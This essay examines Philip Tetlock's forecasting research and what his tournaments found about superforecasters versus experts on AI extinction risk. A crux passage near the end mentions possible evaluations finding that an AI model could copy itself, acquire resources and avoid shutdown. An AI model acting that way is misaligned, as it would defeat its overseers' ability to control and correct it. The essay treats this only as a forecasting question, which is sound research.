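# Philip Tetlock on whether superforecasters or experts deserve more weight on AI risk

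## Who superforecasters are and what Tetlock found about experts

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how accurately people predict political and economic events. Much of his evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for precisely defined events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Superforecasters are roughly the top 2% of participants in his tournaments by accuracy, and most are generalists. His earlier research suggested that subject-matter experts were badly overconfident.

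Specialists now put the chance that AI causes human extinction roughly ten times as high as superforecasters do, and nobody can wait for the outcome to see who was right. People on both sides of the debate over which group deserves more weight cite Tetlock. Those who trust the superforecasters point to the tournament scores, and those who trust the specialists point to his warnings against dismissing expertise. Both can find support in his published work, partly because he asked different questions in the 1980s and the 2010s.

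### The study behind *Expert Political Judgment*

Tetlock began his work on expert judgment in 1984, when he was newly tenured at Berkeley, during an angry debate about the Soviet Union's future. In a 2019 conversation, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalled that liberals feared Ronald Reagan was pushing Moscow back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change at all. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and reformed it. Neither camp had predicted this, but both had ready explanations afterwards. Tetlock decided to collect experts' predictions in advance and check how accurate they were.

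The results appeared in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts each possible answer to a question separately. Each participant saw three possible outcomes and rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

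The experts' main failing was poor calibration. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but Tetlock's experts were much too confident. In 2019, he said that when they were 85% confident an event would happen, it happened roughly 65 to 70% of the time. Two years earlier, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he had told Knowledge at Wharton that events they predicted with 90% confidence happened about 70% of the time.

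Specialist knowledge did not improve accuracy much either. When Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman guessed that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the New York Times. Tetlock considers that a more or less accurate summary of the later data. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), he said the experts also often failed to beat simple extrapolation, which assumes that whatever has been happening will continue.

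These are averages, and individual experts varied a good deal. "What experts think matters far less than how they think," Tetlock wrote in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. He borrowed the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes, who know many little things, draw on several traditions and tolerate contradiction, forecast better than hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere. Experts with a strong need for closure, a hedgehog trait, were especially prone to exaggerate how far they beat chance on longer-range forecasts in their own field.

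One good reason not to rely too heavily on the study comes from Tetlock and his colleagues, who point out that its design gave participants no incentive to do their best. Wary professionals agreed to take part only if Tetlock promised them anonymity, and there were no public winners or losers. The study measured how experts usually perform when little is at stake, and they may be able to perform much better.

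The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, the imaginary dart-throwers who stand for random guessing (Econlib, 2007). Tetlock deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, the ones any specialist gets right. In an earlier Bet On It post, *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan took up the worry that Tetlock's book refutes Caplan's own research, which relies on systematic differences between what experts and the public believe. He answers that a study without the questions on which experts agree cannot discredit what they agree on. That seems right, and it narrows the finding considerably. Tetlock's result that experts add little on the contested questions of their field doesn't show that they know little about the field.

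### The Good Judgment Project

The second body of work began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament. It used the sort of question intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone or whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would be out of office by January. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the five competing academic teams, the Good Judgment Project. By the time the tournament ended in 2015, it had drawn more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*).

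IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so confidence improves a score when it is right and worsens it much more when it is wrong. The tournament's version also added the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles these numbers. Its scale for individual forecasters therefore ran from 0 to 2, and someone who always answered 50% would get 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

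A forecaster needs more than good calibration to score well. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The ability to do so is called resolution. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, therefore split the Brier score into calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. Superforecasters did better than other participants on both calibration and resolution, and much of their advantage came from resolution.

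Their selection was simple. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, whom the researchers assigned at random to different kinds of training and teamwork. At the end of the year they took the 60 best performers, five from each experimental condition, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues report these average scores for the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, by the stage at which people made the forecast:

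| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, untrained people working alone were hardly more accurate than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Superforecasters were about as accurate in that first week as the untrained people were in the last week, when most of the relevant news had already come out.

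If superforecasters had just been lucky in the first year, their scores would have fallen back toward the average in the second, and they did not. But the second-year scores reflect more than the talent that got people selected. Superforecasters now had eleven very able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked very hard, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that they had not yet tested how well ordinary forecasters would do if given the same title. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, a later paper by Mellers and colleagues (2015), describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created, which fits the evidence.

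Some of the project's success had nothing to do with its elite forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues credit gains of about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teamwork and prediction markets. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35% over a plain average. These gains have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence and open-mindedness. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, found that the best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often a person updated a forecast.

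The project won, and its best combined forecasts beat the rival teams by 40%. Those forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts, a figure that includes the easy final days of each question. But even skilled forecasters did badly on a question about whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or worse before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on that question, which was worse than the score of untrained people working alone.

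The two 2014 papers use other volunteers and rival research teams as comparison groups, rather than experts, and their questions stayed open for about three months on average. *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, a 2017 podcast from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the project's methods beat thousands of intelligence staff with access to classified information. That result is striking, but it concerns professional analysts and leaves open how a generalist would do against a scientist on the scientist's own subject.

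### How the project weighted its forecasters

The tournament also forced Tetlock's team to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. Tetlock credits the project's statisticians with the method, which he explains in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. The average of a crowd's forecasts usually beats most of its members. An average that gives more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, regardless of their credentials, beats the plain average.

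Tetlock's statisticians then pushed the average forecast toward 0 or 1, which they called extremizing. For example, the director of the CIA might ask his advisers how likely it is that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound, and each might say 0.7. If they have all read the same file, the answer is about 0.7. But if one relies on satellite pictures, another on informants and a third on intercepted messages, each has evidence the others lack, so the combined probability should be higher than 0.7. Extremizing turned 0.7 into roughly 0.85.

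The project's rule, as Mellers and colleagues described it in 2019, combines the forecasts on an odds scale and then applies an exponent estimated from past data. A probability of 0.7, for example, is odds of 7 to 3. An exponent of 2 turns those into odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.845. An exponent of 1 changes nothing, and one below 1 pulls the forecast back toward 50%. If five advisers had all started from even odds, used completely separate evidence and each arrived at 0.7, the correct way to combine their forecasts would be to multiply their odds, which gives a probability close to 99%. One might expect a figure of about 0.85 from people whose information overlaps a good deal.

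The adjustment is risky, and Tetlock admits that it did "occasionally crash and burn". Still, the combined forecast was very hard to beat. In the tournament's second year, it was outperforming 99.8% of the individuals whose forecasts went into it. Tetlock tried to beat it himself that year. He could have copied it, but he second-guessed it on questions where he thought it was too aggressive, and he told Conversations with Tyler that he ended up in the middle of the superforecasters.

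The same logic applies to agreement within any group. A hundred specialists who trained in the same departments and read the same papers provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions, and sixty superforecasters who share their reasoning in teams provide far fewer than sixty.

### What Tetlock says experts are good for

Popular accounts of the 2005 book are harsher than the book itself. Kahneman, in a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* quoted by The New Atlantis, wrote that specialists predict worse than dart-throwing monkeys. Harford (2026) still repeats a milder version in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, calling them "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". The British politician Michael Gove invoked the book during the Brexit campaign to support his claim that Britain had had enough of experts.

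Tetlock told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that using the book to justify not listening to expert opinion on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading". He said he was not promising that the experts would be right, but that "completely ignoring them is dangerous". According to the New Statesman, he complains in the preface to that year's new edition that the media took the book to mean experts know nothing, and that "know-nothings" then treated this as proof that knowledge is useless. He told the magazine that he had never seen the book as a final answer, and he stressed how much individual experts had differed.

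Tetlock made this correction without retracting the finding. In the same year he told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but "not very good at forecasting". He repeated the point more tentatively in 2019. Experts are good at generating questions, he said, and "I'm not so sure they're good at generating the answers." He did not say in either remark that specialists' probabilities deserve deference.

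Tetlock thinks people can predict something well without understanding it, and vice versa. In the New Statesman, he gives the examples of astronomers who for centuries predicted the positions of the stars while explaining them by religion, and of today's geophysicists, who can explain plate tectonics but often fail to predict earthquakes. So a specialist may understand a danger better than anyone and still estimate its probability poorly. Tetlock does expect better explanations to lead to better predictions in the long run.

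Thousands of scored predictions support the claim that experts are overconfident. The claim that they excel at asking questions has less support, since it rests on Tetlock's judgement from long experience. In 2019 he was still urging that the next generation of tournaments pay as much attention to the quality of questions as to the accuracy of answers.

On Conversations with Tyler in March 2020, Tetlock was asked whether epidemiologists, other social scientists or his own superforecasters should estimate how far people would cut back on risky behaviour during the pandemic. "I think you'd want an interdisciplinary team," he said, rather than choosing one group. He then described a weighting rule that favours recent forecasts from the best forecasters in the field and makes the combined forecast more extreme when people who normally disagree start to agree.

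## What Tetlock has said about AI since 2015, and whether he gives his own probability

Tetlock was talking about a pandemic in that interview. AI has usually come up in the same way, because he studies forecasting and interviewers ask him about whatever people are worrying about at the time. From 2016 to 2019 he used AI mainly as an example when explaining his methods, and the harm he mentioned most often was job loss. Human extinction became a central subject of his research in 2022. He does not appear to have published his own probability that AI will cause it.

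### Jobs and timing, 2015 to 2019

*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book that Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, discusses AI mainly as something that might compete with human forecasters or work with them. Tetlock interviewed David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, about why a machine can look up which two Russian leaders swapped jobs but struggles to predict whether two Russian leaders will swap jobs in the future. This question concerns how well AI can forecast and has little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

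In March 2016, three staff members of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked Tetlock how they could improve their forecasting. Many of their grants depended on developments years away, so it would take a long time to learn whether their predictions were accurate. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), a summary by the staff rather than a transcript, he suggested working out what they would expect to see soon if their long-range expectations were right. The example in the summary was AI advancing quickly enough to disrupt labour markets, for which early signs might include feats like the recent victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, or driverless Ubers by the end of 2017.

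They also discussed when developers will build strong AI, which usually means AI that matches human intelligence in all areas. Tetlock recommended that people who disagree about this try adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opposing sides work out what evidence would distinguish their views. In the version he described to Open Philanthropy, each side proposes questions with checkable answers that it expects to predict more accurately than its opponents. A side wins by predicting the answers to its opponents' questions more accurately than they do. For instance, someone who expects strong AI within ten years might choose questions about next year's AI test scores, and a sceptic might choose questions about how many firms will replace staff with software. If the sceptic predicted the test scores more accurately, the other side would find it hard to dismiss the result.

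Extinction does not come up in the 2016 notes, and it was not an obvious part of the AI discussion the following year. 80000_Hours (2017) listed the questions its interviewer asked Tetlock in *Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks*. One was when an AI would easily beat human judgement, and a separate one was how accurately people predict unlikely disasters.

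Tetlock said more about AI in June 2019, in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He asked whether AI was on course to drive a "fourth industrial revolution" that would displace large numbers of white-collar workers by 2040 or 2050, and joked that this was the kind of lofty abstraction one hears at Davos. His other AI scenario was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, which he called "almost a Terminator scenario" because the machines would launch attacks without human direction. So he was already willing to discuss violent outcomes, though ones far less severe than human extinction.

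He recorded a long podcast at the same conference, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Asked which research he would like others to take on, he said he wanted forecasters to be able to tell whether the world was heading toward "nuclear war or strong AI dislocating labor markets or whatever", which presents AI as an economic danger rather than a mortal one. When the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, brought up global catastrophic risks, Tetlock replied with general points about very small probabilities and did not mention AI. When Wiblin suggested that people might at least forecast computing power decades ahead, Tetlock agreed that this might work for some things and asked whether Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling their transistor count about every two years, still held.

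### How a question cluster works

Tetlock brought up these AI scenarios to illustrate what he calls Bayesian question clusters, which are sets of short-range questions chosen because their answers shift the probability of a long-range scenario. He designed the clusters to give people feedback on their judgement within a reasonable time. Most questions in the intelligence community's tournament closed within a year, but someone who makes a forecast about 2050 may not live to see the result.

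A cluster starts with the scenario. Subject-matter experts suggest events that would be more likely in the next few years if the scenario were coming. They also give each of these signs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if the scenario is coming than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means the sign is useless as evidence, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more informative the sign. Forecasters predict the signs and are scored on them as usual. As each result comes in, anyone with a probability for the scenario can update it by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio.

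In the robotic-warfare cluster, the most telling sign was that Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas would complete an Army land navigation course untethered by 2020 (likelihood ratio 2.5). The next was that an unmanned combat aircraft would defeat a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020 (likelihood ratio 2.0).

Tetlock did not attach a starting probability to the scenario in the talk, so the 20% in this example is purely illustrative:

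| Signs seen so far | Odds for the scenario | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Robot completes the course | 2.5 to 4 | about 38% |
| Aircraft also wins the dogfight | 5 to 4 | about 56% |

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, once you know whether the scenario is coming, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. That is doubtful here. Better machine vision and control software would help both the robot and the aircraft, so one advance could produce both signs. If the dogfight added no evidence beyond what the robot had already provided, the probability would stay at 38%.

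The starting probability also matters a great deal. Someone who began at 1% and accepted both ratios would end up at only about 5%, so two people can agree on what happened and how informative it was and still be far apart. They may also disagree about the ratios. A sceptic who gave the robot sign a ratio of 1.1 would move from 20% to about 22% after seeing it, and scoring short-range questions would not show that this was a mistake.

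This is the weakest part of the method. Tetlock did not claim that his list of signs was correct, and he said it depended on the accuracy of the subject-matter experts. Yet he doubts that experts are good at producing answers, and the method needs them to produce likelihood ratios. Each ratio compares two probabilities that the experts have to estimate, and testing those estimates would take many scenarios whose outcomes are already known. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the ratios are all guesses, but that a precise guess is easier to change.

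He mentioned one other tool for events too rare to score: checking whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, nobody should think human extinction from AI is more likely than human extinction from all causes combined. Such checks can expose muddled thinking, but a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Tetlock said he and his colleagues were working on both clusters and consistency checks but did not have a solution.

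### Which signs came true

The industrial-revolution cluster had at least five signs. In 2016, AlphaGo would beat the world Go champion. In 2018, driverless Ubers would carry paying passengers in Las Vegas and a medical version of Watson would beat the world's best diagnosticians. By 2020, half of American accounting jobs would be automated and spending on robotics would exceed $155 billion.

AlphaGo did beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Tetlock thought this raised the probability of the scenario "a little bit". The two predictions for 2018 failed. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in March 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Watson never outperformed the best doctors. American firms also did not automate half of their accounting work by 2020. In June 2019, before some of these dates had passed, Tetlock concluded in *Fireside Chat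 with Philip Tetlock* that the future was arriving "more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015".

That was a fair reading of his list, but the trend did not last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI development and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, superforecasters most of all.

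The warfare signs had mixed results. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The program flew a simulated F-16 rather than an unmanned aircraft, so it might not count under a strict reading of the question, but it fits the question's intent. Atlas does not appear to have completed an Army navigation course by the deadline.

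A sign that fails to appear should lower the probability, but the size of the drop depends on both of the probabilities behind the likelihood ratio, and Tetlock gave only the ratios in his talk. Suppose the experts had thought Atlas was 50% likely to finish the course if robotic warfare was coming and 20% likely if it was not. The ratio is 2.5, and a failure multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. If they had thought the chances were 5% and 2%, the ratio would still be 2.5, but a failure would multiply the odds by 0.97, because hardly anyone expected the robot to succeed anyway. If the probability again starts at an illustrative 20%, the dogfight would raise it to 33%. Atlas's failure would then lower it to about 24% in the first case and leave it almost unchanged in the second.

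The scenario's own 2025 deadline has also passed. By then drones had become central to the war in Ukraine, though people piloted most of them. Whether that counts as widespread autonomous robotic warfare depends on the definitions of "widespread" and "autonomous". Tetlock defined neither word on stage, although his own tournaments would have required a more precisely worded question.

### Extinction and the two camps, from 2022

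In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts forecast and debated threats to humanity. The tournament had four stages and 169 forecasters and ran from June to October, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. A year later, FRI organised an adversarial collaboration between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. These studies focused on humanity's survival, whereas the main concern had previously been jobs.

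The idea of two opposing camps was older. Tetlock proposed an adversarial collaboration on strong AI to Open Philanthropy in 2016, and in 2019 he suggested using short-range questions to stage a debate between "Steve Pinker-style optimists and doomsters". Steven Pinker is a psychologist known for arguing that human life has been getting steadily better. Tetlock's example question, again unrelated to AI, was about infant mortality in Africa over the next three, five or ten years.

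The XPT added evidence of how hard it is for the two camps to persuade each other. The economist Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours, in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, that the superforecasters and experts moved very little toward each other after months of discussion. Tetlock had offered a procedure for settling a disagreement about dates in 2016, and by the mid-2020s his institute was studying why a disagreement about extinction persisted.

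These studies have many authors and show what Tetlock considered worth measuring, so one can't infer from them how dangerous he thinks AI is. His own views may also have changed less than his research topics suggest, because much of the wider debate moved from jobs to extinction over the same years, and a researcher who studies disagreements will tend to follow current ones.

In his latest project, Tetlock returns to the idea of learning from events that can be observed sooner. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford notes that the smaller losses are observable and that we might learn something about the larger ones from them. As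 with question clusters, someone still has to judge how strong the connection is. An AI accident that killed a thousand people could mean that worse was coming, or it could frighten governments into preventing it.

### Does Tetlock have a number of his own?

Tetlock does not seem to have publicly stated a "P(doom)", a personal probability that AI ends in disaster, though many people in the AI debate now do. He has given so many talks and interviews that it is hard to be completely sure, but he did not offer one in his long conversations of 2019 and 2020. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

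Tetlock helped to run the XPT, but its figures are not his own estimates. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 3%. AIRO's figures are not his either. They come from AI forecasters and concern catastrophe rather than extinction. These forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a disaster of that size from any cause.

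Tetlock also uses made-up numbers to illustrate a point. In both of his 2019 conversations he imagined someone who was 72% confident in the UN climate panel's forecasts, to show that such a person would annoy both sides of the climate debate. He told 80,000 Hours that the person was hypothetical and that he had not read enough to reach an estimate himself. A careless reader could still mistake the 72% for Tetlock's own estimate.

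Later in the same exchange, Wiblin asked how to make sense of conflicting claims about climate change. Tetlock answered that he had learned never to pretend to be an expert on anything his forecasters were working on. "I'm a process guy," he said, and asked why anyone should care about his opinion. When Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler in March 2020 what mistakes smart people were making about the coronavirus, Tetlock similarly protested that he was being asked to play amateur epidemiologist. He does not say in these interviews why he gives no figure for AI, but the same policy would explain it.

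Tetlock has made some personal forecasts. At 65 he expected to live into his early eighties. He also predicted that people would become more aware of the limits of their own knowledge. He admitted that this sounded "almost delusional" in 2019, but he thought the forecast would look good by 2030 or 2040. So he has no general objection to predicting things decades ahead, though he seems more reluctant when other people are forecasting the same question for his research.

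His own results in the Good Judgment Project give him a reason for that reluctance. He told Conversations with Tyler that when he second-guessed the combined forecast in the tournament's second year, his changes made it significantly worse. He added that finishing in the middle of the superforecasters did not make him one. That finish probably overstates his skill, since he could see the combined forecast throughout.

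Tetlock attributed the difference between himself and the best forecasters to patience and temperament. He said superforecasters will dig into the details of obscure problems for very little money, while his own attention tends to wander between subjects. He had also found it hard to trust extremizing. In 2019 he recalled comparing its results with his own judgement and thinking, "Oh my God. Is it going that far?"

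Wiblin had asked Tetlock about this kind of deference in 2017, describing people who give their own judgement no more weight than anyone else's. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that he had "never been able to impose that kind of monastic discipline" on himself. He added that the line between relying on general statistics and relying on one's own knowledge of a case is blurry. Someone might start from a 35% divorce rate, hear that a particular couple has been quarrelling, and raise the estimate for them, as a good forecaster should.

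If Tetlock did announce a P(doom), his own experience suggests it should count for less than a well-constructed average of many people's forecasts. But he knew which average to trust in 2012 because the project had scored its forecasters for a year. Nobody has a scored record of predicting human extinction, so his experience does not show whose forecasts should go into the average.

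## What the tournaments with AI experts showed, and whom Tetlock would weight more

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, but researchers can ask superforecasters and experts the same questions and see whether either group persuades the other. FRI did this in the XPT, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. From June to October 2022, participants gave probabilities for disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and for dozens of shorter-range events. They made their last updates on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

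Over four stages, the participants revised their forecasts and written reasons while discussing them with teammates. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. Accuracy was harder to reward on the long-range questions, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. For these questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

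Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had set out the method a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Researchers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. If the other team is working hard on the question, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest estimate. They called this a "silver standard" and advised treating it warily, which seems right, since a group can agree and still be wrong.

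### How far apart the groups were

The 89 experts came from several fields, so "experts" can mean all of them or only the AI specialists. These are the median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI specialists) |
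| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |

The median forecast of AI extinction that FRI published for AI specialists is 3%, though online commenters sometimes quote 3.9%. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, also gave 3% in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Elsewhere in the interview, he recalled the gap on AI as 6% versus 1%, but those figures are for extinction from any cause.

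The AI specialists' estimate for extinction was therefore about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups differed partly over how soon very capable AI will exist. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to about 1% when FRI asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. That is still only about a third of the specialists' figure.

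People who estimated a higher risk from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. This suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general, which knowledge of AI would not settle.

The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. That doesn't necessarily mean the lower numbers are closer to the truth. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do, so if the typical answer is low, people with low estimates will be good at guessing it whether or not it is correct.

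These numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight.

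### Why neither side persuaded the other

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Tetlock is one of the paper's five authors, so its explanation of why the disagreement persists is probably the closest he has come to publishing his own.

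The authors say the result would be puzzling if the participants were methodical Bayesians, who should usually end up closer together after exchanging their best evidence. It is less puzzling if participants have limited time and attention and look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and if they do this more freely when there is little risk of embarrassment. That risk is higher for forecasts of next year's spending on AI, which will soon be checked, than for forecasts about 2100.

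Their evidence is that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and that they overestimated how worried other people were about the long range. The second finding does suggest a bias, but the first has a more innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual predictions for 2024. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris, that the beginning of an exponential curve is very hard to distinguish from a flat line.

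Tetlock and his co-authors also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events, so they do not present the superforecasters' 0.38% as the correct estimate.

Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten most of the details by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Many experts also weren't there to argue by the end, since 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

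### Which experts took part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. Critics say this makes the expert median too high, because specialists who had never thought about extinction were less likely to sign up. FRI says in its report that the experts who signed up cannot be considered representative of their fields.

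Karger replied to concerns about selection that it could also work in the other direction, since the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who stayed may have been more worried than average. He added that the experts' figures were close to those in earlier studies.

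That last point helps less than it seems to, because earlier surveys of AI researchers were also voluntary. Worried people may have been more likely to answer them, so the surveys could share the same bias. His stories about people who stayed away are useful, but they don't show how large the effect was on either side.

Newer figures also suggest caution about what "experts" believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who give AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance of doing so by 2050. These estimates cover a much shorter period than the tournament's 12% by 2100, so they don't contradict it, but they are far below the numbers the most worried specialists give.

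### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested whether the two sides would converge if they engaged more deeply. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, again including Tetlock, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

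The researchers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the gap between superforecasters and experts in general. The main question was also broader than the tournament's. It covered existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

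The sceptics began with a median of 0.10% by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but some of that drop had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, which makes misunderstanding a much less likely explanation for their disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the question, though nobody has tried that.

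### What would change their minds

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

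That is a tenfold increase, but the sceptics did not expect to make it. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by each answer's probability. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and has a 1% chance of moving up to 1% should drop only to about 0.09% if the event doesn't happen. So the sceptics expected to learn almost nothing from the crux, even though it could change their minds a great deal.

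Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer to this question would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. That is only about 5% of the disagreement, and this was one of the best questions they found. Near-term economic effects of AI did not look like strong cruxes. That makes it harder to apply Tetlock's earlier cluster of questions about white-collar jobs to extinction, because both sides could agree on what happened to accountants and still disagree just as much about extinction.

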